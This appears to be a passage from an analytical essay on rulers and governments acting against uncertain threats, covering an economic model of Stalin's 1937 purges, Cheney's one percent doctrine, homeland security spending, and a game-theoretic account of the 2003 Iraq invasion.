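Suppose that a country has 1,000 people, that 100 of them are enemies, and that the ruler is safe once enemies are no more than 8 per cent of the population. The better his police are, the fewer people he has to remove:

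| Police accuracy (ρ) | People labelled as enemies | People removed | Enemies removed | Innocent people removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 90% | 180 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| 70% | 340 | 159 | 33 | 126 |

In the last row, the ruler removes more people than there are enemies in the country, yet two thirds of the enemies remain. The innocent deaths gain him nothing and make his task slightly harder, because each one raises the enemies' share of the people who are left. He accepts them because he cannot tell enemies from innocent people and because, in the model, killing is much less bad for him than losing power.

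Police need not be very bad to produce Stalin's 5 per cent. If one person in a hundred is an enemy and the police classify 84 per cent of people correctly, only about one in twenty of the people they label as enemies will be enemies, because innocent people far outnumber enemies. Anyone who searches a large population for a rare threat faces this problem.

In the model, a ruler removes more people when he has more enemies, when his police are less accurate at identifying them, and when he is less secure. The model leaves out the possibility that killing people turns their relatives and neighbours into enemies, in which case a purge might never reach its goal.

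### Testing the model on three campaigns

Gregory and colleagues compared Order 00447 and the national operations with the earlier campaign against the kulaks, which began in 1930. Stalin set a limit of 60,000 executions and camp sentences for the kulaks he considered most dangerous. By May 1930 the police had reached 65,000, including 18,000 executions, and had deported about 100,000 families.

In 1930 the police knew fairly well whom they were looking for, since anyone could see who owned land and livestock. The leadership refused requests for higher limits and complained when local officials went after peasants who were not rich. About a third of the people the police arrested were shot or imprisoned. In 1937 the targets were much vaguer. The police had far more files and informers, but many denunciations came from personal grudges or torture. About 85 per cent of the people they arrested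 were shot or imprisoned, and the state prosecutor's office largely ignored the 50,000 to 60,000 letters of complaint it received each month. Worse information coincided with more killing and less concern for the innocent, as the model predicts.

The model explains the effect of Stalin's security less well. By 1937 he controlled the party, the army and the police much more firmly than in 1930, which under the model should have meant fewer deaths. Gregory and colleagues reply that worse information and a larger number of suspected enemies outweighed this. That may be so, but they measured none of these three quantities precisely, and with just three campaigns to compare, it would be hard for the evidence to contradict the model. They say that the facts are consistent with the model but do not prove it, and Sonin (2008) repeats the point in *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns*.

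The 85 per cent conviction rate also does not fit one version of the model, in which the police arrest people at random and then decide who is an enemy. If enemies are a minority and the police do better than guessing, that version cannot produce a conviction rate above 50 per cent. The police in 1937 had mostly decided who was guilty before they made the arrest, rather than arresting people at random.

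The national operations are the weakest part of the test. Gregory and colleagues rate the information behind them as extremely good because Soviet internal passports recorded nationality, and they suggest this is why the operations needed no quotas. But a passport could not show who would help an invader, and the police were not even careful about nationality. In the Perm region, only 390 of the 4,142 people they arrested in the German operation were German. Across the country, Germans made up a little over a third of the people sentenced in that operation. If "enemy" means someone who would have helped Germany or Poland, the information was very poor. That would fit the model's main idea, that ignorance leads to more killing, but it would leave the lack of quotas unexplained.

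The economists later published their work as *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011). Its most useful result for other cases is that a ruler who kills many innocent people is not necessarily irrational or badly informed about the odds, because he may know the odds and not care.

### Bad information, regional bosses and Stalin's character

James Harris, a historian of the Stalin period, puts more weight on misperception. In his account, Stalin's police and intelligence services expected to find conspiracies and kept reporting them, so he came to believe in threats that did not exist. Events in Western Siberia support this. In June 1937 Yezhov's deputy told the regional police chief that Yezhov attached great importance to uncovering an underground network there. In response, the chief sent fabricated evidence, which Yezhov passed on to Stalin, and on 28 June the Politburo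 set up a troika to deal with the supposed rebels.

This is compatible with the economists' model, which takes the ruler's beliefs about his enemies as given. Stalin could have known that many of the individual cases were false and still have greatly overestimated the number of real enemies. More arrests would not have corrected that estimate, because torture made almost every suspect look guilty.

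Getty gives regional party secretaries a much larger role. He argues that Stalin wanted contested elections to weaken them, and that they feared losing and pressed him into a campaign of mass killing instead. His main evidence is the same decision on Western Siberia, which he thinks the regional party leader obtained from Stalin. Khlevniuk finds no sign that Stalin ever meant to allow real competition at the polls. He also points out that the secretaries lacked the power to dictate to anyone. Of 58 regional first secretaries, 24 had lost their posts by July 1937 and 11 more lost theirs that month. Almost all were gone by the end of the year, and most were shot. Khlevniuk is a sharp critic of Getty, but his evidence on this point is hard to dispute. Regional officials did make the killing worse by competing for higher quotas, but they did so to please Stalin.

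The remaining explanation is Stalin's character. The historian E. A. Rees attributes his behaviour to a psychopathic personality, and others have called him paranoid. The economist Mark Harrison thinks that being a dictator produces this kind of suspicion. His *Stalin and Our Times* (2005) draws on Ronald Wintrobe's idea of the dictator's dilemma, in which a ruler who becomes more powerful is less able to trust what people tell him about their loyalty. He may then see plots that do not exist or miss a real one. Harrison expects a risk-averse ruler to prefer the first mistake. A risk-neutral ruler might well prefer it too, because he loses only one official if he shoots a loyal one but could be killed if he misses a real plot.

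Wintrobe also argued that a ruler who wants as much power as possible will keep repressing people past the point where repression makes them more loyal. He accepts losing some supporters in return for frightening the people who might act against him. Harrison adds that a reputation for cruelty and unpredictability helps the ruler, because officials are more careful when they cannot tell what he will tolerate. This may explain the show trials, but it does not explain the mass operations well, because Stalin kept them secret. The police told the families of people they had shot that their relatives were in prison.

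*The Rational-Choice Dictator* (Harrison, 2006) treats Stalin's rationality as a hypothesis that lets research continue, whereas "Stalin was paranoid" ends it. Harrison does not claim to have proved the hypothesis, and its usefulness for research is a reason to try it first, not evidence that it is true. Stalin's character could also have mattered even if he was sane. Another ruler with the same police reports and the same fear of war might have cared more about the lives of innocent people, and in the formula that would have counted more heavily against killing.

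### When rulers purge the people around them

Alongside the mass operations, Stalin was destroying the Soviet elite, the people who might have removed him. Of the 1,966 delegates to the party congress of 1934, the police arrested 1,108 and shot 848. In a statistical study of dictatorships, the political scientist Jun Koga Sudduth (2017) found that rulers tend to purge their elites when those elites are temporarily least able to mount a coup, for instance just after the ruler has taken power in a coup himself. A purge can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent, so a ruler who feels threatened may have to put up with his rivals until he is safer.

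Stalin fits this fairly well. In 1930 he could defeat his opponents in the party but was not strong enough to kill them, and the Politburo still sometimes overruled him. By 1937 it had stopped meeting formally, and he could have almost anyone arrested. The eliminations model predicts less killing as a ruler becomes more secure, but it deals with ordinary citizens, who cannot organise a coup when the arrests begin. A ruler may need to be secure before he can purge people who could organise one. His restraint towards powerful rivals is therefore weak evidence that he will tolerate them once he no longer needs to.

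### What the purges cost and whether they removed a threat

The purges did serious damage to the state they were supposed to protect. In June 1937 a secret court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the leading Soviet military thinker, and seven other commanders. Three of the country's five marshals died in the purges. The historian Roger Reese counted about 34,000 officers discharged from the army in 1937 and 1938, about a third of whom were back in service by 1940. The army was short of experienced commanders when Germany invaded in 1941, although its rapid growth would have caused a shortage anyway.

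The purges also reached civilian organisations. In 19 districts of the Kama region, near the Urals, 229 directors of factories, state farms and tractor stations had lost their posts by early 1939, most of them through arrest. Only seven of the people who held such jobs when the mass operations began were still in them. The police also arrested more than 18,000 wives of supposed enemies and took away about 25,000 children.

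There is little to support Molotov's claim that the purges of 1937 were why the Soviet Union had no fifth column during the war. Almost everyone the police shot was innocent of the spying and terrorism they were accused of, according to a History News Network article. Some of the victims certainly hated the government, and a few might have helped the Germans, but nobody can say how many. After the German invasion, hundreds of thousands of Soviet citizens served with German forces. One of their leaders was Andrei Vlasov, a general who had not been purged. In 1941 and 1942 Stalin still relied on summary executions and units posted behind the front to stop his soldiers from running away.

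The mass operations met armed resistance in the North Caucasus. According to one account, thousands of Chechens and Ingush joined guerrilla groups. Between February and December 1938, insurgents carried out 98 raids in which they killed party and state officials. The regional party leader responded by asking Stalin for another troika.

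## The one percent doctrine after September 11

The one percent doctrine is the idea that a government should respond to a 1 per cent chance that terrorists are getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. The name comes from a 2006 book by the American journalist Ron Suskind, who attributed the idea to Dick Cheney, vice-president under George W. Bush. The enemy was al-Qaeda, which had killed about 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 but was far weaker than the United States. If Suskind understood Cheney correctly, the doctrine was a zero-tolerance policy towards one kind of small threat.

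### The November 2001 briefing

In the autumn of 2001 a Western intelligence service told the CIA about a meeting in Afghanistan that August. Two Pakistanis, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhri Abdul Majeed, had talked with Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, about how al-Qaeda might build a nuclear device. Mahmood had been director for nuclear power at Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, and Majeed was a prominent nuclear engineer. They belonged to a charity called Umma Tameer-e-Nau (UTN), which had also offered its expertise to Libya.

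George Tenet, the director of the CIA, briefed Cheney in late November. Suskind read his account of Cheney's response aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. In it, Cheney says that if there is even a 1 per cent chance that the Pakistanis are helping al-Qaeda to get a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty", and adds, "It's not about our analysis". Suskind told The American Prospect that this rule guided American policy for years and made suspicion enough to justify using the country's power.

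Suskind was not at the briefing, and when an extract from his book appeared, the Columbia Journalism Review complained of its "corny recreated conversation". But Tenet, who was there, confirms the 1 per cent figure in his memoir *At the Center of the Storm* (2007). He writes that Cheney asked whether al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon, and a CIA analyst replied that it probably did not, but that he could not assure Cheney of this. Cheney then said that if there was a 1 per cent chance, "you have to pursue it as if it were true".

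The two accounts are not fully independent, since Suskind's book relies heavily on the CIA's side of the story and came out a year before Tenet's. In Tenet's version, Cheney spoke of the need to "pursue" a report, which can mean investigating it, a much less drastic step than responding as if it were true. Tenet does not mention the line about analysis, so Suskind is the only source for the part of the doctrine that dismisses evidence. Tenet thinks people have misinterpreted the remark, and he is convinced that Cheney did not mean to ignore contrary evidence or to apply the rule to every threat. But Tenet agreed that conventional risk assessment no longer applied to terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, so even on his account Cheney wanted to do more than weigh the odds in the usual way.

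### What became of the plot

Bush sent Tenet to Pakistan the next day. Its president, Pervez Musharraf, objected that the Americans were worried about "men hiding in caves". Pakistani officials had already questioned seven members of UTN's board, but politely, letting them go home every evening. After Tenet's visit they questioned the men harder, and American experts came to help with lie-detector tests. Mahmood admitted to the meeting and said he had given al-Qaeda a rough, hand-drawn bomb design. He had told bin Laden that the hardest part was getting the nuclear material. Bin Laden asked what would happen if al-Qaeda already had it, and Mahmood could not tell whether the question was hypothetical.

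On 20 December Bush added UTN and the two scientists to the American list of supporters of terrorism, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. Tenet believed that the CIA and its partners had broken up UTN's dealings with al-Qaeda at an early stage.

The analyst who told Cheney "probably not" seems to have been right. Nobody found an al-Qaeda nuclear bomb, and American government analysts concluded in 2002 that the group did not have one. The journalist Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, found no evidence that its search for nuclear weapons had ever gone beyond talk. The simplest kind of bomb needs about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and all known thefts between 1993 and 2006 added up to less than 8 kilograms. The WMD Commission, an official inquiry, judged in its *Case Study* on Afghanistan that the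 intelligence agencies had correctly assessed al-Qaeda's limited ability to cause mass casualties, although the invasion revealed important new information about its research.

The response to UTN itself was modest, consisting mostly of a flight to Islamabad, some diplomatic pressure and several months of detective work. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have justified the same response if there was any real chance of a nuclear attack. The doctrine changes the decision only when the response would be much more demanding.

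### The price of treating 1 per cent as certain

Suppose a nuclear attack on an American city would cost $1 trillion. A 1 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of $10 billion, so a risk-neutral government would pay up to $10 billion to remove the danger completely. A government that followed the doctrine and treated the attack as certain would pay up to $1 trillion, a hundred times as much. The risk-neutral government would spend $200 billion to remove the danger only if the chance of attack were at least 20 per cent, but the government following the doctrine would spend it at 1 per cent. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the same point about insurance: nobody should pay more than $100 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000.

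The overspending gets worse when there are many threats. Imagine 50 unrelated plots, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The chance that at least one of them is real is about 39 per cent, so the government would be foolish to ignore them all. The total expected loss is $500 billion. Treating every plot as certain would justify spending up to $50 trillion, nearly five times what the American economy produced in 2001. The government could not afford this, and it could not use the doctrine to choose among the plots, since all would count as equally certain.

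Risk aversion does little to justify treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty. In one common model, losing a given share of income hurts equally at any level of income. A country with an income of $10 trillion would then pay up to about $10.5 billion to remove a 1 per cent chance of an attack that would cost it $1 trillion, which is slightly more than the expected loss. If the attack would destroy nine tenths of its income, the country would pay up to about $230 billion, or two and a half times the expected loss. Treating that attack as certain would justify paying up to $9 trillion.

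People who discuss the doctrine often treat two claims as one. The first is that a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe deserves action, which can easily be true. The mathematician John Allen Paulos points out that doctors routinely vaccinate people against diseases they have much less than a 1 per cent chance of catching. The second is that such a risk deserves the same action as a certainty. Paulos (2006), in *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine*, imagines a doctor who sees a patient with a sore throat and fatigue, estimates a 1 per cent chance of cancer and orders chemotherapy because more tests would take too long.

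It is sensible to test the patient, because tests are cheap, can be repeated, and show whether anything drastic is needed. At low probabilities, the best action is often a different kind of action, not just less of the same one. It therefore matters a great deal whether Cheney said "pursue" or "treat it as a certainty". If he meant only that the CIA should investigate every lead about a terrorist bomb, however weak, he was probably right.

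### Unknown probabilities and maximin

The best defence of the doctrine is that nobody knew the probability. The CIA could not have shown that the chance of a plot was 1 per cent and not 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent, so any expected loss calculated from such a figure would also have been a guess. Economists call this uncertainty, as opposed to risk, where the odds are known. Designing Decisions' *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World*, a blog essay, argues that Cheney was looking for a rule suited to such cases. On this view, "one percent" was a figure of speech for a possibility that nobody could rule out.

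Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on terrorist weapons of mass destruction and attended the briefing, gives this defence some practical support. He argues that before September 2001 analysts would probably have dismissed a plot to hijack several airliners at once as too elaborate. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010), he says that the usual bias in this field is to treat an absence of information as an absence of threat. He accepts that a terrorist is unlikely to get a nuclear bomb, but in *Proliferation and Terrorism* he says that governments must still deny terrorists any possibility of success, "however remote".

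Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It is the obvious rule for someone who knows what could happen but not how likely it is. Suppose a $200 billion programme would certainly prevent the $1 trillion attack. The worst outcome is a $1 trillion loss if the government does nothing and a $200 billion loss if it acts, so under maximin it should act.

But this works only if the programme is certain to succeed. If the attack might still happen, the worst outcome of acting is to pay for the programme and suffer the attack, a total loss of $1.2 trillion. Under maximin, doing nothing is then the better choice. No real counterterrorism measure is perfect, so strict maximin is a much weaker defence of the doctrine than it first appears.

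Designing Decisions relies on a more refined rule, known as maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker lists every probability estimate that he cannot rule out, works out how each action would do on average under each estimate, and judges the action by its worst result. In symbols, he chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

min over p in P of E_p[u(a)],

where P is the set of estimates, u(a) is how good the outcome of the action is, and E_p is the average calculated with estimate p.

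Suppose estimates of the probability of the $1 trillion attack run from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and a $20 billion programme would cut that probability by four fifths. The rule uses the worst estimate, 5 per cent, so doing nothing has an expected loss of $50 billion. Acting costs $20 billion and leaves a 1 per cent chance of attack, for a total of $30 billion, so the government should act. If the highest estimate were only 1 per cent, doing nothing would have an expected loss of $10 billion and acting would total $22 billion, so the government should not act. The rule makes a government more cautious, but the government would treat a 1 per cent chance as a certainty only if other estimates were close to 100 per cent, and the CIA's analyst had just told Cheney that al-Qaeda probably had no bomb.

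A government known to follow a worst-case rule is also easy to manipulate. Designing Decisions notes that an enemy does not need to build a weapon if a rumour of one will produce the same expensive response. Al-Qaeda seems to have tried this. On 8 November 2001 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that he had nuclear and chemical weapons "as deterrent", and al-Zawahiri added that anyone with $30 million could buy a suitcase bomb in Central Asia. Bergen calls these claims psychological warfare with no basis in reality.

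Such a rule also makes it hard to learn from mistakes, because officials can take a lack of evidence as proof that the enemy is hiding well. In June 2003 the United States told the United Nations that there was a "high probability" that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within two years. No such attack came. Mowatt-Larssen suggests that counterterrorism may have disrupted the plans, or that al-Qaeda's leaders could not get the big weapons they wanted and would not settle for less. They had called off a cyanide attack on the New York subway because they wanted "something better". He also admits that their talk may have been sabre-rattling. Each explanation fits the lack of an attack, so officials could have kept whichever one they already believed.

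### When acting has its own worst case

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats Cheney's rule as a version of the precautionary principle, an idea best known from environmental regulation. In its strong form, the principle requires a government to act against a possible danger even if the evidence is uncertain and the cost is high. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objects mainly that the principle is incoherent. Precautions create risks too, because they have side effects and use up money that could have reduced other dangers, so a government that applied the principle to every danger could neither act nor refrain from acting.

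The UTN case shows how this could happen. If the United States did nothing, Pakistani scientists might help al-Qaeda get a bomb. If it pushed Musharraf too hard, his government might fall, and officers who sympathised with al-Qaeda might take over a country that already had nuclear weapons. The second risk was plausible, since Tenet believed that UTN had some support from officers opposed to Musharraf. Anyone who put both chances at 1 per cent and treated both as certain would have to both press Musharraf and leave him alone. Maximin would not help much either, because the worst outcome is about equally bad either way. Officials could choose only by asking which disaster was more likely, which they are not supposed to do under Suskind's version of the doctrine.

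In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. Governments should take the expected loss from a catastrophe seriously even when it is very improbable, because people tend to treat small chances as zero. They should count the panic and economic disruption that follow a disaster as well as the direct damage, and they may reasonably do somewhat more than the expected loss alone would justify, to gain a margin of safety. If they cannot estimate the probability, they may concentrate on removing the worst case, provided that this does not impose too great a burden or create a comparable danger. This principle would have supported sending Tenet to Pakistan, but it would support a war only after officials had considered the war's possible consequences.

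The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron reviewed Sunstein's book in the London Review of Books in April 2008. He described the doctrine as liberating for officials, because they no longer had to establish that something had happened before responding to it. Waldron was more interested than Sunstein in the consequences of that freedom, including torture. Many opponents of torture make an exception for a prisoner who knows where a nuclear bomb is about to explode. Waldron argued that, under the doctrine, officials need only a small chance that the bomb exists and that the prisoner knows about it to invoke this exception. If they held a hundred prisoners, each with a 1 per cent chance of knowing, they could justify torturing all of them, although on average 99 would have nothing to tell. The 1 per cent threshold is lower than the 5 per cent in Stalin's speech of 1937, though Cheney was talking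 about a nuclear plot, not prisoners.

Waldron's other example is American officials' suspicion that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of its targets in digital pictures. They sent soldiers to Grand Central Station in New York several times in 2003 because of this suspicion, which turned out to be unfounded. Waldron compared the officials to a man who sees coded threats everywhere and cannot decide which to deal with first.

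He accepted Sunstein's point that precautions can cause disasters of their own, and thought the Iraq war had proved it. But he complained that Sunstein gave too little attention to justice. Sunstein was willing to measure a loss by what people would pay to avoid it, which makes poor people's losses look small because they have less money. The threshold formula has a similar gap if C counts only the acting state's losses. A powerful state can then get a very low threshold by making other people bear the harm from its precautions.

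### Whether the United States followed the rule

Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine*, a blog post about Suskind's book, observes that the Bush administration did not treat every 1 per cent threat as a certainty. Almost anything has a 1 per cent chance of happening, so a leader who follows this rule can justify acting whenever he likes. The post concludes that the doctrine was mainly an excuse for ignoring unwelcome analysis.

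North Korea is the usual counterexample. In June 2006 it had a long-range missile on a launch pad, and William Perry, a former American defence secretary, called for a strike to destroy it. In the White House's *Interview of the Vice President by John King, CNN* (2006), Cheney said he believed that North Korea had developed nuclear weapons and that he did not know what the missile was carrying, but he declined to support a strike. He said that anyone who attacks another country had "better be prepared to not just fire one shot", and he described North Korea's missiles as fairly rudimentary. He was weighing the likely consequences of a strike against the size of the threat, as strategists ordinarily do.

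Cheney could have replied that his remark was about terrorists, not states. In *MTP Transcript for Sept. 10* (2006), Tim Russert of Meet the Press pointed out that North Korea's stock of potential bombs had doubled or tripled since 2000. Cheney answered that the real threat was an al-Qaeda cell in an American city with a nuclear or biological weapon, and that this threat had driven the administration's thinking since 2001.

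A fairer test is therefore a case that involved both al-Qaeda and nuclear weapons, and Tenet describes one. From late 2002 to the spring of 2003, the CIA received a stream of reports, which it considered reliable, that al-Qaeda's leaders in Saudi Arabia were negotiating to buy three Russian nuclear devices. The Saudis arrested or killed much of the group's local leadership, but the CIA never found out what had happened to the devices. Bush wanted to know how to get more help from Russia. Tenet telephoned the Russian defence minister and sent Mowatt-Larssen to Moscow, where Russian officials took notes but refused to discuss the security of their weapons. The two countries were still not cooperating closely when Tenet left office in 2004.

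A government certain that al-Qaeda had bought three nuclear weapons would surely have done more than this. The United States held back, presumably because threatening Russia would have been dangerous and might not have worked. Tenet had made a similar choice in Islamabad. He knew that Musharraf's advisers included A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology abroad and whose network bin Laden had tried to contact, but he put off discussing Khan to concentrate on UTN.

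So American officials still weighed the downsides of acting, even against the threat the doctrine was meant for. They followed leads energetically when they had little to lose and held back when the other side could make trouble. The Cato Institute essay argues that a government cannot take precautions against everything, so it chooses which dangers to act on according to what it already wanted to do, and then talks about uncertainty. It adds that nearly everyone who tells Americans about foreign threats has something to gain from making them sound serious. The doctrine may still have had an effect, because even a rule that officials apply selectively can make it easier to win an argument for action. This could have mattered a good deal when the target was a weak state such as Iraq.

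### The cost of homeland security

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, found in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) that the United States spent more than $1 trillion extra on homeland security in the decade after the September 11 attacks. By 2009 the country was spending about $75 billion a year more than in 2001.

Mueller and Stewart then calculated that, to be worth the money, this spending would have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, of the kind attempted in Times Square in 2010, when a car bomb failed to go off. For comparison, Bergen cites a count of 172 people charged or convicted in Islamist terrorism cases in the United States in the nine years after September 2001. None of the cases involved a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

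In an earlier study of aviation, Stewart and Mueller estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life they saved, while armed marshals on flights cost about $180 million. Both measures were meant to stop another hijacking, which was unlikely in any given year, but only the doors were good value by the standard of American regulators, who usually accept a cost of between $1 million and $10 million per life saved.

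One reply is that attacks were rare because the security worked. Cheney and Mowatt-Larssen both suggest something like this, but they mainly credit the campaign against al-Qaeda, much of it abroad, which the $75 billion does not include. The reply also weakens Mueller and Stewart's argument less than it seems to, because they calculated how common attacks would have to be without the spending for it to be justified, rather than assuming that attacks would have stayed rare. A defender of the spending has to believe that the country would otherwise have suffered several attacks a day, or a few enormous ones.

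The more serious reply is that an attack could be enormous. If the extra $75 billion a year removed all danger of a $1 trillion nuclear attack but had no other benefit, the chance of such an attack would have to be at least 7.5 per cent a year to justify the spending. At 1 per cent a year, the spending would be worth only $10 billion a year, and the attack would have to cost $7.5 trillion, about half of American economic output in 2009, to justify the full amount. Someone who expects a nuclear attack to wreck the economy or start a larger war might accept that figure. But most of the money went on guarding airports, borders and buildings, which probably did not remove much of the nuclear danger.

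## The invasion of Iraq in 2003

On 20 March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq in a preventive war, with help from Britain and a few other allies. President Bush said that Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi ruler, was hiding chemical and biological weapons, was trying to build a nuclear bomb and might give such weapons to terrorists. Iraq's programmes to make these weapons had ended years earlier. Iraq was also a weak state. An American-led coalition had driven its army out of Kuwait in 1991, and United Nations sanctions had held back its economy ever since.

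### The case for acting early

The White House had published its reasoning in the National Security Strategy of September 2002. The chapter *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* argued that the Soviet Union had been cautious and had kept its nuclear weapons as a last resort. "Rogue states" such as Iraq, it said, took more risks and saw such weapons as "weapons of choice", so the threat of retaliation was less likely to deter them. International lawyers had usually accepted a first strike only against an imminent attack, such as one by an army that was visibly mobilising. But a state or a terrorist could hide a biological or nuclear weapon and use it without warning. The United States would therefore act early, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

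The White House called this preemption, though most of what it described was prevention. It acknowledged uncertainty about when and where an enemy would attack, but not about whether the enemy had the weapons at all, which turned out to matter more in Iraq.

### What the agencies and inspectors reported

In September 2002, with the debate about war already under way, senators asked the intelligence agencies for a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Senate Intelligence Committee later noted, in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, that the agencies had never before devoted such an estimate to the subject. This counts against the view that the intelligence produced the policy.

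In the estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002), the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including perhaps 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it added in the previous year. Most of the agencies thought that Saddam had restarted his nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb between 2007 and 2009. Their main evidence was that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they believed were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

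The agencies had high confidence in their judgment about chemical and biological weapons, but only moderate confidence in their estimate of when Iraq would get a nuclear bomb. They had low confidence in their ability to tell whether Saddam would share weapons with al-Qaeda, the link that made a weak country's arsenal a danger to American cities. They also thought he was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for fear of giving it a reason to invade, and would be most likely to attack if he believed an invasion was coming. On that view, going to war to prevent an attack would make one more likely.

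Some experts disagreed. The State Department's intelligence bureau found no compelling case that Iraq had a coherent nuclear weapons programme, and it thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. Specialists at the Department of Energy also thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The public saw little of this disagreement, because the unclassified version left out the dissenting agencies and the table of confidence levels, and used phrases such as "most analysts believe" instead (Carnegie Endowment, 2004).

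UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 after four years away. UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003) reports that in January Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that with Iraqi cooperation he should be able to give credible assurance "within the next few months" that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme. By 7 March his staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no sign of a revived programme, he told the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003). He said that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were not authentic. He also reported that much of Iraqi industry had decayed too far to be much use for building a bomb.

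Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, was more guarded. His inspectors had found no evidence of banned work in the mobile food-testing laboratories they had seen, and no underground sites for making or storing chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had begun to destroy missiles that flew further than the UN allowed. But its records were still incomplete, and only 10 of the 38 people he had asked to interview in private had agreed to his terms. Thirteen days before the invasion began, he said that settling the main open questions "would not take years, nor weeks, but months".

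### What Iraq actually had

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials. The group concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* and its other key findings (2004) that in 1991 Saddam had ended the nuclear programme and Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons. Iraq had given up its biological weapons programme by 1996. The missiles were a real violation, and engineers had drawn up plans for others with a range of up to 1,000 kilometres.

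The team also found that Saddam wanted chemical weapons again, and eventually nuclear ones, once sanctions ended. He had no written plan, but his lieutenants understood what he wanted. Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. The agencies were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons but less wrong about Saddam's long-term aims.

The agencies' mistake was understandable. After the 1991 war, inspectors had discovered that Iraq was hiding far more than anyone had realised, so in 2002 the agencies assumed that they were again seeing only part of what was there. They had little fresh evidence because the inspectors had left in 1998, and they took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was concealing things successfully.

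### Why a power may attack a state that is not arming

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explained how such a war could happen even if both sides were rational. They observed that most large, sudden shifts in power happen because a state decides to arm, whereas in the usual account of the commitment problem power shifts by itself, for instance because one economy grows faster than another. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, gives the example of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Both grew fast but chose not to build powerful militaries or nuclear weapons, and the United States never regarded them as threats.

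A state that decides to arm also has to wait, perhaps for years, before it has a usable weapon. A rival that detects the effort can attack in the meantime, and fear of such an attack may stop the state from arming at all.

Suppose a strong state suspects a weak one of building a bomb:

- Trying to build the bomb costs the weak state 6, and having it would be worth 30.
- An attack costs the weak state 60 and always destroys the programme.
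- If the weak state gets the bomb, the strong state loses 100.
- Attacking costs the strong state 20.

If the strong state can see everything the weak state does, there is no war. The weak state knows that the strong one would rather attack and lose 20 than let it arm and lose 100, so it does not arm. The strong state sees this and leaves it alone.

Suppose the strong state has only a 20 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme in time. If it attacked only when it had evidence, the weak state would gain by arming, since 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 60 − 6 = 6. The strong state therefore can't assume that a suspect is innocent because it has found nothing. But if it attacked every time, arming would be a waste of money, so the weak state would not arm and the strong state would have no programme to attack.

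In the only stable outcome, both sides are unpredictable. When the strong state finds no evidence of arming, it attacks half the time, which is just enough to cancel the weak state's gain from arming. The weak state arms about 24 per cent of the time. Because the strong state would have caught some of those programmes, the chance that a suspect is arming falls to 20 per cent when it finds nothing, so four out of five attacks it makes without evidence are mistakes. That 20 per cent chance equals the strong state's threshold for action (20/100), so it is indifferent between attacking and waiting.

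Making the attack cheaper increases the proportion of mistakes:

| Cost of attacking | Chance that the weak state arms | Chance that it is arming if nothing is found | Attacks without evidence that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 12% | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 6% | 5% | 95% |

The model's most surprising result is that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. A state that can attack with little loss to itself needs less suspicion to justify an attack. Potential targets know this and arm less often, so a larger share of the states it attacks are harmless.

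Imperfect inspections can prevent this. With these numbers, once the chance of detection is above about 27 per cent, the weak state loses by arming even if the strong state attacks only when it has evidence. The weak state can then choose not to arm, and the strong state not to attack. A modest improvement in inspections could therefore make a large difference, as long as both sides know about it.

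*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) applies this to Iraq. American military dominance had made it look as if the United States would lose little in a war against a weak state. The attacks of September 2001 then made American officials less confident that they would spot a danger in time, and more afraid of what would happen if they did not. North Korea and Iran could have done more damage in return, which helps to explain why the United States chose Iraq.

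### Were American officials really uncertain?

David Lake, another political scientist, thinks this account makes the decision look more reasonable than it was. In a reply quoted by Debs and Monteiro, he says practically everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons. If so, they acted on a false belief, and a model about uncertainty does not explain their decision. Lake had already argued in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) that both governments deluded themselves, and that theories of war as failed bargaining leave out domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a country after defeating it.

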